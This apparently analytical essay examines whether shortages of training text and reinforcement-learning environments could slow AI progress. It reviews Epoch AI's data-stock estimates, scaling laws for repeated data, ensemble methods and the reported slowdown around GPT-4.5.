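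Ord also estimated the returns from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a competition mathematics test, a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer each question raised accuracy from around 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from around 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half as large, so Ord concluded that reinforcement learning compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to produce the same gain as a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer questions.

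Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord concludes a lot from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It cites an experiment in which a better training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with much less compute than OpenAI used. Because compute is on a logarithmic scale, doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold increase to a 100-fold one. Epoch AI expects that the slope has improved since o1, in large part because of better and more varied tasks and environments. If so, estimates of what reinforcement learning compute can achieve depend partly on what training data will be available.

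The better method is called ScaleRL and comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Its results fit an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others mainly helped a model approach it sooner. With the tasks and method fixed, extra compute brings a model closer to A but never past it. The study focused on training methods, so it provides little evidence about how far new tasks could raise the ceiling.

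### More environments and more varied ones

*RLVE* (2025) varied the number of training environments. Each environment generates problems, checks the answers automatically, and raises the difficulty as the model improves. The researchers trained four models under an identical setup on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. They then tested the models on 50 environments kept out of training. Every model did better on this test when trained on more environments.

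In another experiment, the team trained a strong 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 400 environments. Its average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.4 percentage points. Continuing the model's original reinforcement learning with over three times as much compute added only 0.5 points. The model had apparently learned most of what it could from its original tasks, and a wider range of tasks made further compute useful again. This is good evidence that data matters independently of compute, though the model was tiny by commercial standards.

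Variety seems to matter more than the number of problems. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on either 25,000 real programming-contest problems or 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments. The synthetic set gave better results on mathematics tests, although both sets were about code. On programming problems, it also raised the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

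A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), concludes that each doubling of the number of environments improves performance by about the same amount, but that the gains soon level off if the environments are too similar. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) says that adding more varied environments also has diminishing returns.

The evidence on how soon returns diminish is weak. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained three models to use software tools and found a larger gain from increasing the number of environments from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. The paper suggests that the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. If performance rose with the logarithm of the number of environments, the second gain should be about 30% as large as the first.

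Commercial developers also need environments that cover many kinds of work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that skills learned in narrow environments quickly break down elsewhere. A model that has practised on one company's expense software may struggle with another's. willdepue thinks that models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally broad data for those tasks.

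### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. They credit 18 months of progress to post-training. Researchers disagree about whether post-training teaches a model new abilities or helps it use the ones it already has. The answer affects how many tasks developers will need, because bringing out an existing ability may take very little data.

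Two studies from 2025 suggest that a small amount of training data can greatly improve a model's mathematical reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a Google reasoning model's worked solutions to 1,000 selected questions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on a 30-question competition mathematics test from 27% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 examples from which they had selected the 1,000 gave 53%, or one more correct answer. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues report similarly large gains from 817 examples. They argue that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining and needed only a few good demonstrations of how to use it.

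Both studies used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. *s1* also distilled its thousand examples from Google's model, so their low cost excludes the cost of training that model. Small datasets may also work best in subjects like mathematics, which pretraining covers well. The studies therefore provide little evidence that a small dataset could teach skills such as an analyst's working habits, if the web contains almost no record of them.

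Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem. With many attempts per problem, up to hundreds, the base models solved more problems. A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. These results suggest that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, but lets them solve few new ones.

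That is roughly what we would expect from a single GRPO update, which can only reinforce what the model has already done at least once. Over a long run with gradually harder tasks, the effects can build on one another. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles and science questions. The trained model solved some problems that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. Epoch AI similarly holds that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that no amount of extra thinking would previously have made possible.

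The studies tested different tasks and lengths of training, so both could be right about their own cases. A short run on familiar mathematics may mostly bring out existing ability, while a long run through well-graded tasks can add to it. If so, the longer kind of training depends much more on the supply of environments.

### Can models build the environments?

An environment can be seen as a way to turn compute into data. Once a developer has built it, the model can produce as many scored attempts as the compute allows. Developers also reuse the successful attempts as training text at other stages. *RLVE* uses automatic problem generators, so even new questions take almost no effort to produce. On this view, environments are an up-front cost, and a forecaster who tracks compute will capture most of the progress that follows.

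But people wrote those generators by hand, and their tasks eventually stop producing useful data as models improve, so each stronger model needs new environments. If people have to do most of the building, environments are a separate input whose growth depends on how quickly companies can find, train and supervise experts. If models can build them, compute can supply that input too.

Models already do much of the work of building environments for programming. In SWE-smith, a model installs a repository and then introduces bugs, for example by subtly changing a working function. Software keeps a bug only if the bug breaks at least one existing test. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a system that has generated over 1,000 environments in which models practise using software tools. Each environment runs on a database, so a program can check exactly what the model changed.

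The generated environments aren't always as useful as those based on real work. *EnvHarness* (2026) compared them by giving an agent the same number of environments from each source and saving the lessons it learned as written skills, without retraining the model. The agent scored 52.1 on a test of real software bugs after practising on unmodified benchmark environments and 50.4 after practising on SWE-smith's generated ones. It did best with environments designed around what it still couldn't do. Automatic generation may therefore help more when it targets a model's weaknesses than when it only produces more tasks.

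Graders are harder to automate outside programming and mathematics. A test can show that a program works, although it may miss a poor design that will cause trouble later. There is no equivalent test for whether a legal memo is good. Kourabi and Patel report that people still wrote most grading rubrics in early 2026, although some companies were trying to have models write them. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many AI-written copies of websites were too buggy to be useful.

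*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* expected models to take over building reinforcement learning environments gradually, first helping people build mediocre ones and later building good ones alone. In 2025 it estimated that models were perhaps three years from building environments mostly on their own, but they have improved quickly since then, and the estimate may already be too cautious. The post also argued that better environments were unlikely to cause a sudden jump in capability, because developers had been improving them all along and past trends already included the benefit.

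Mercor's revenue suggests that developers still needed people in 2026. If 60–70% of it went to contractors, they received around $400 million in the first half of the year, mostly for work commissioned by companies that build foundation models. Spending might also rise because models make each expert more productive, so it doesn't measure how much human work goes into one environment. Expert hours per useful task would be a better measure, but no developer has published that figure.

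## Is usable training text running out, and how far can it be stretched?

Pretraining still starts from text that people wrote, even if models later rewrite some of it, and the supply of that text grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If both rates hold, compute will eventually outgrow the text. When that happens depends on how much usable text exists and how much a model gains from seeing the same text again.

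### How Epoch AI counted the text

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human text in three steps:

1. **Raw stock.** They used Google's index as a stand-in for the public web and estimated that it holds 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulations, which allowed for uncertainty in each number, gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
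2. **Quality.** Much of the web is junk or duplicates. From experiments with filtering, they judged that developers could use 10–40% of the text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance.
3. **Repetition.** A model can learn more from a second pass over the same text. They judged that repetition could make the stock worth 3 to 5 times its size.

Middle values for the two adjustments (20% and about 4 times) give around 400 trillion tokens. The published estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure includes repetition, so it represents only about 80 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text.

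The amount of usable text also depends on how strictly a developer filters it. The DCLM team kept 1.6% of its pool, and keeping the same share of the indexed web would leave only 8 trillion tokens. FineWeb filtered less strictly and kept 12% of Common Crawl by Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate of the archive's size, or 6% by the DCLM organisers' larger count.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated when developers would use up the stock by projecting the size of training sets in two ways, weighted equally. One projection continued the past trend, in which the largest sets grew about 2.4x a year and had reached roughly 10 trillion tokens by 2024. At that rate, they would reach 330 trillion by 2028. The other projection started from a forecast of training compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. Together, the two gave a median date of 2028 for full use of the stock, with an 80% interval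 of 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal model trained on all of it would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Developers who train smaller models on more text would use up the stock sooner. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, a training run with a given amount of compute needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. The stock would then run out in 2027, when the largest training run would use about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a ratio up to 100 times the usual one could be the most profitable choice, and that developers who adopted it would use the whole stock by 2025. No disclosed training set came close to the size of the stock.

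### What the 2022 forecast got wrong

In an earlier version of the study, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues forecast a much earlier shortage. They expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They warned that these dates relied on unrealistic assumptions, including no major innovations in data efficiency. They gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

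Their forecast of demand was quite good. The largest training sets reached roughly 10 trillion tokens in 2024, which was about their estimate of the total stock of high-quality text. But that year Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the supposed total, and developers went on to build larger sets.

The forecast failed because it underestimated the supply. In 2022 the team assumed that about half of all high-quality text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which are limited. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from repeated text raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

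Both corrections came from learning to use existing text, since the web itself had hardly grown. This is a reason to doubt any precise date for when the supply will run out. But the next estimate won't necessarily rise too, because developers already filter the web carefully and the 2024 figure already includes the benefit of repetition.

### "Peak data" and the largest known training sets

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." He compared data to fossil fuel and pointed out that there is only one internet. The comparison fits the supply of data, which people created over decades and cannot quickly replace, but training on a web page doesn't destroy it the way burning fuel does.

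Disclosed training sets kept growing for at least another year. In 2025 Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and Meta reported 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Llama 3 used 15 trillion, and 2.4x growth from there would give 36 trillion, so these models were on trend.

If the trend continued for another year, training sets would reach about 86 trillion tokens in 2026. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 32 trillion for the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek says only that both trained on more than 32 trillion. These lower figures might be an early sign that training sets have stopped growing, but the evidence is weak because DeepSeek has less compute than the leading American companies, which don't publish their token counts.

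Training sets of 36 to 40 trillion tokens are about an eighth of the 300 trillion estimate, and between a third and a half of the 80 to 100 trillion distinct tokens behind it. The second comparison is fairer if the sets' tokens are mostly distinct, but it still overstates how much human text developers have used, because the totals can include synthetic text, as Qwen3's does.

### Why sparse models need more text

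The 2028 date assumes 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. Many leading models are now sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, per token.

One argument, made on an internet forum, is that sparse models will run out of training text sooner because they train best on more tokens per active parameter. In experiments from early 2025, the best number of tokens per active parameter was about 3 times the usual figure when an eighth of the parameters were active, and 6 times when a thirty-second were. The forum estimate for a very sparse model is 240 tokens per active parameter, which is 6 times the 40 that Meta found best for its largest Llama 3 model.

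Under the rule C = 6ND, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens at a ratio of 240 tokens per parameter, compared with 115 trillion at a ratio of 20. At the higher ratio, developers would use up any given stock of text with a twelfth of the compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, they would reach that limit about a year and a half earlier.

The direction of this effect seems right, but its size is uncertain. Half of the twelvefold change comes from starting at 40 instead of 20, and the corrected Chinchilla law implies that the best ratio hardly changes with scale. Sparse models also get more capability from the same compute. A developer training a sparse model who runs short of text at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore have a better model than a conventional design would have produced with the same compute.

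### Training on the same text several times

The simplest way to stretch a dataset is to use it more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to find out how much each repeat is worth. They assumed that every repeat teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the value of all the repeats gives, to a close approximation:

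D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. D′, the effective number of tokens, is how many fresh tokens would have been equally useful. The fitted value of R* was 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. The table applies the formula to 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb.

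| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average value per token, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion | 100% |
| 2 | 30 trillion | 30 trillion | 98% |
| 4 | 60 trillion | 56 trillion | 93% |
| 8 | 120 trillion | 99 trillion | 83% |
| 16 | 240 trillion | 159 trillion | 66% |
| 32 | 480 trillion | 215 trillion | 45% |
| 64 | 960 trillion | 242 trillion | 25% |
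| No limit | no limit | 246 trillion | approaches zero |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as having four times as much text. Going from 32 passes to 64 doubles the compute but adds only 27 trillion effective tokens. The developer in the earlier scaling-law calculation had only 15 trillion tokens and would begin to run short at about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four passes would raise that threshold to just over 10²⁷ FLOP.

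The experiments support the first few rows well, at least at the scale the team tested. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens. Muennighoff's team also found that replacing up to half of the ordinary text with Python code didn't lower average scores on language tasks. Doubling a dataset with code and then making four passes would therefore stretch it about eightfold.

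The lower rows are less reliable. The formula implies that extra passes can never do harm, and the team left out some runs in which they did. A model that sees the same text too often begins to memorise it, a problem known as overfitting, and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this:

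L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

This version counts repeated tokens as fully useful but adds a penalty for each repeat. The penalty increases with the size of the model, N, and decreases with the amount of distinct text, U. The constant P measures how severe the overfitting is. A more detailed version fits better and makes each repeat more harmful than the last.

The two laws predict different optimal models for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so Lovelace's team trained both. The older law's model had 950 million parameters and was trained for seven passes over the data. The new law's model had 2.2 billion parameters and was trained for three passes, and it predicted new text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 19.3 (lower is better). Once repetition starts to do harm, a developer does better to use extra compute for a larger model.

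### Does repetition work for very large datasets?

Readers have questioned whether Muennighoff's results apply to datasets hundreds of times larger. A dataset of trillions of tokens already contains many explanations of common ideas in different words, so in a sense a single pass repeats them. But some things appear only a few times even in a huge dataset, and a model could still learn more about those from a second pass.

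Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested whether R* is really constant. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion distinct tokens and found that R* fell as models grew and as the number of tokens per parameter rose:

R* = K × (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

In this formula, D is the number of distinct tokens and K is a constant. The two powers of N almost cancel, so R* depends mainly on D, and under the fitted law repeats are worth less in a larger dataset. For a 600-million-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter, R* is about 4, so repeating the text endlessly could make it worth at most five times its size. If the law held for 15 trillion tokens, R* would be only about 0.2, and the ceiling would be around 18 trillion effective tokens instead of 246 trillion.

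That projection extends to a dataset 500 times larger than any in the experiments, and the fitted exponents have wide margins of error. Qin and colleagues make a milder claim, that the popular rule of four passes over the data suits models with around 3 billion parameters and that larger models should be trained with fewer. They also project that paraphrasing the text stops helping for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

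If repetition loses most of its value at this scale, Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock is too high. The stock would be close to the 80 to 100 trillion distinct tokens, and at the past rate of growth developers would reach the limit more than a year earlier than forecast.

### Spending compute to save text

Changing the training method can also make a dataset go further. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, by the team that later developed megadocuments, examines how good a model can get with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, both extra passes over the data and larger models eventually caused overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

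The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes memorising harder. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With the new settings, loss fell steadily as models grew. Lovelace's team similarly found that 10 times the usual weight decay reduced their overfitting constant, P, by about 70%.

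The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models that train separately on the same text and combine their predictions. Each model starts with different random parameters and trains on the text in a different order, so each learns somewhat different patterns. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size.

Kim and colleagues measured the benefit by how much more text the ordinary method would have needed to reach the same loss. It would have needed 2.1 times as much to match their best single model, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models. They projected that this factor would reach 5.17 with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation because every member has to process each request, but distillation can avoid most of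 it. A single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text generated by an eight-model ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

They also tried the approach on a more practical task, teaching mathematics to an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. They call this a 17.5-fold data saving. The comparison favors the ensemble, because the single model used the original settings, which they had already found how to improve.

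Researchers extended these methods in 2026, and several groups now compete on Slowrun, a benchmark that allows 100 million tokens of FineWeb and almost unlimited compute (*Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, 2026). In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed to build an ensemble by saving many copies of a model during one long training run. They repeatedly raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to push the model towards a new solution, then lowered it and saved a copy. Each new copy also learned from the previous one's predictions. After 960 passes, the combined models matched what the benchmark's standard method would achieve with 12.9 times as much text. Most of that saving in text came from older ideas, since an ordinary ensemble had already reached about 10 times with 256 passes.

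In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on both normal text and copies with some tokens hidden. With strong weight decay already in place, adding these copies helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. The idea came from diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens and had seemed much better than ordinary models at learning from scarce text. They found that the ordinary models had done worse mostly because of poorly chosen training settings. In one comparison, stronger weight decay reduced the ordinary model's loss from 3.88 to 3.42 and the diffusion model's from 3.60 to 3.48.

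Nobody knows whether these savings would hold at commercial scale. Slowrun's dataset is 360,000 times smaller than Qwen3's. Kim and colleagues tested datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the saving stays about the same as datasets grow. Qin and colleagues' results for repetition suggest otherwise, although they did not test ensembles or distillation.

The compute needed is a more immediate obstacle. By the 6ND rule, training the five-model ensemble took about 10,000 times as much compute as a single compute-optimal pass over the same 200 million tokens, if each model made the 16 passes that the team's usual settings imply. At the same ratio, a 15-trillion-token dataset would need about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, well above the 5 × 10²⁸ that Epoch AI expected for 2028. Leading developers would therefore have enough compute to use only the less demanding versions of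 these methods on their main datasets, though they could use the full versions on small, valuable collections such as the mathematics text. Even cutting the data needed fivefold across the whole dataset would delay the limit by less than two years if training sets kept growing 2.4x a year.

### Private text, images and video

Much of what people write never appears on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding both to a high estimate for the public web gives about 3,000 trillion, which would delay full use of the stock by only about a year and a half. Developers are unlikely to get most of the added text, because training on private messages would violate users' privacy and invite legal challenges, and competing companies control the platforms. Social media posts are also probably worse training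 material than ordinary web pages.

Licensed text is easier to get legally. DeepSeek says it trains on data licensed from third parties as well as public data, but it doesn't say how much of it is licensed. Developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paid writing is therefore a poor source of general text, but it can be worthwhile for skills that the web barely covers.

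Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of images at 300 trillion tokens and of video at 1,350 trillion, counting each image or second of video as about 30 tokens. They concluded that adding these to the stock of text would not be enough to prevent a shortage. A language model may also learn less from a token of video than from a token of text. Scientific and financial databases could supply far more data, including millions of terabytes of genetic sequences a year, but it is unclear how much a model would learn from them about language or reasoning.

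## Would a data shortage break the link between compute and progress?

The link between compute and capability could break in two ways. Capability might stall while developers keep adding compute, which would make compute-based forecasts too fast. People expect this when they talk about a data wall, the point at which a lack of new useful data limits what further training can achieve. Capability might instead keep rising while training compute stays level, and the forecasts would then be too slow.

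Only a stall in capability would be evidence of a data shortage. If capability rises without extra training compute, something else must be improving, and better data is one candidate. A shortage and an improvement in data could happen at once in different areas, for example if general web text ran short while companies kept producing better programming tasks.

### How well can compute replace data?

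Economists use production functions, formulas that turn amounts of inputs into an amount of output, to study what happens when one input stops growing. A common one is:

Y = (½C^ρ + ½D^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

C is compute, D is useful data and Y is their combined value for training, and all three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are strict complements when σ is zero, like left and right shoes, and perfect substitutes when it is infinite, like two brands of petrol. In the table, data stays fixed while compute increases. The equal weights and the values of σ are invented for illustration.

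| How well compute replaces data | Y with 4x compute | Y with 16x compute | Y with 1,024x compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Well (σ = 2) | 2.3 | 6.3 | 272 |
| Perfectly (σ infinite) | 2.5 | 8.5 | 513 |
| No shortage: data grows as fast as compute | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |

When compute quadruples once, strict complements give no gain, and good substitutes give a little over half of what they would with no data shortage. Poor substitutes give 1.6 and good ones 2.3, a gap that would be easy to miss in noisy benchmark scores. After five quadruplings, the figures are 2 and 272. If training compute grows fivefold a year, five quadruplings take a little over four years, so a two-year record may be too short to show which row describes AI.

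If σ is below 1, Y has a ceiling that no amount of compute can raise. The Chinchilla law implies a σ below 1. When its two exponents are equal, it has the same form as this function, with parameters in place of compute, and exponents of about 0.36 correspond to a σ of 1/1.36, or 0.74. Loss therefore has a floor when a developer runs out of text and can only make the model larger. Repetition, synthetic text and reinforcement learning all use compute to get more out of the data, so they raise σ. Small-scale experiments have measured how much they help, but nobody has published a measurement for a leading commercial model.

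### GPT-4.5 and the reports of a stall

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 was the best opportunity to look for a stall in progress. Headlines had declared scaling dead the previous autumn, and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 would be the last model OpenAI built by the old method of ever larger pretraining runs, and that it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) listed enormous costs, diminishing returns and a dwindling supply of good data as problems with that method.

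Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a typical rate, the run used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4 reportedly used about 25,000 older, slower chips for 90 to 100 days, or 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow puts the increase in pretraining compute at tenfold, which is consistent with these figures, and finds that GPT-4.5's results were on or slightly above the earlier pretraining trend.

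Other results also suggest that the extra compute helped. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-4.5 scores 138. GPT-4.5's score is 2 points above the trend line for leading models that had no special training in reasoning.

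But two years of software improvements also contributed to those 12 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 134 in October 2024, and tmychow estimates that it was several times smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI's own reasoning model, o1, had reached 143 in December. GPT-4.5 therefore disappointed mainly because developers had found cheaper ways to build a better model.

The evidence on whether data was the constraint is mixed. In a discussion of GPT-4.5 summarised in Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the OpenAI team said, "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce", and described research as limited by data instead. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the constraint was chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 of them at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 for months while the company also had to serve users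 and run experiments. The team's statement is closer to first-hand, but the team was explaining a model that had already been built, while Josh You was explaining why nobody had built a bigger one.

A data shortage should not have mattered yet, judging by token counts alone. For GPT-4.5's estimated compute, the corrected Chinchilla law gives an optimum of 17 to 36 trillion tokens, well below the 80 to 100 trillion distinct usable tokens behind Epoch AI's estimate of the stock. Sparse models need more tokens, however, and the best text is only part of that stock. We can also infer little from GPT-4.5 about training runs a hundred times larger.

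One forecaster on an internet forum has tried to estimate how much a data shortage would slow progress. The forecaster assumes that there are 200 trillion distinct tokens, about half of them text, and that developers will make up any shortfall partly by repeating data and partly by enlarging the model. A 2028 training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 4.5 times the available data. With enough data, its extra compute and sparser design would give it about 30 times the effective compute of a 2026 model, but the shortfall would reduce that to perhaps 20 times. From 2028 to 2031, an 11-fold increase in compute would have the effect of a roughly 7-fold increase. On these guesses, a shortage slows progress without stopping it. However, they depend on repeated data remaining useful, which experiments by Qin and colleagues call into question for large datasets.

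### Better models from smaller training runs

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 150 on the index and was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made post-training so much more useful that developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

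The table shows how loosely scores followed the size of the training run.

| Model | Release | Score on the index | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 2–3 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 | 1.2–5.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | less than GPT-4.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | not published |

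Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, used far more but didn't clearly beat smaller rivals. It isn't a good example of a data shortage, since Transformer describes it as pretrained on more data than any earlier model. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggested to Transformer that xAI had tried to make up for weaker algorithms by spending more.

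Ho observes in the Epoch AI essay that capability rose with little growth in training compute. This is true of final training runs, but it is much less clear that capability rose without growth in total compute. OpenAI's projected spending on all research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of that compute went into experiments and some into generating data. Ho also thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its o3 model from GPT-4.5, in which case GPT-4.5's large training run contributed to later progress.

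Progress shows no sign of stalling in 2026. The index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models, and Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that trend gives about 168 for early November 2026. In "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026", Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, at the top of the trend's 90% range.

It is harder to say whether capability was still outgrowing training compute by then. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but the leading companies don't publish the size of theirs. Epoch AI had predicted in September 2025 that post-training compute could not keep growing at its pace at the time for much more than a year, and that the largest runs would then start growing again. Developers could afford larger runs, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth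 in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. A forecaster who relies on compute could reasonably argue that the gains of 2026 came from bigger training runs, and no published data rules this out.

Steady progress also doesn't rule out a data shortage. Davidson argues that a lack of good web text held AI back in 2025, compared with a world with more of it, but that reinforcement learning made up the difference. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress will slow by 2030 because of limits on data or energy, but also plausible that it will continue or become much faster.

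### Inference compute as a rival explanation

Models now use much more compute to answer each question (inference compute), and this could explain much of their progress without any improvement in data. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separates the two ways reasoning training helps. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, training raised a model's score by 6 percentage points when the length of its answers stayed the same. Letting the trained model write up to 30 times as much raised the score by another 28 points, so longer reasoning accounted for 82% of the gain. If this holds generally, progress has stayed linked to compute, because developers moved the compute from training to use.

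Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a model also uses more compute when it takes on a bigger job, just as a person spends longer on a report than an email. The fairer test is whether the model's cost has risen as a share of what a person would charge for the same work. An analysis on an internet forum puts that share at around 3% for the longest tasks that leading models complete half the time, and finds that it hasn't increased as models improved. Longer reasoning may still have been necessary for the gains, but this evidence suggests that developers haven't been paying more for the same amount of useful work.

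Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains why nobody can say precisely how much each factor contributed. On three of its four measures of capability, progress sped up to two or three times the earlier rate when reasoning models arrived. Over the same few months, developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and began training models to write out their reasoning.

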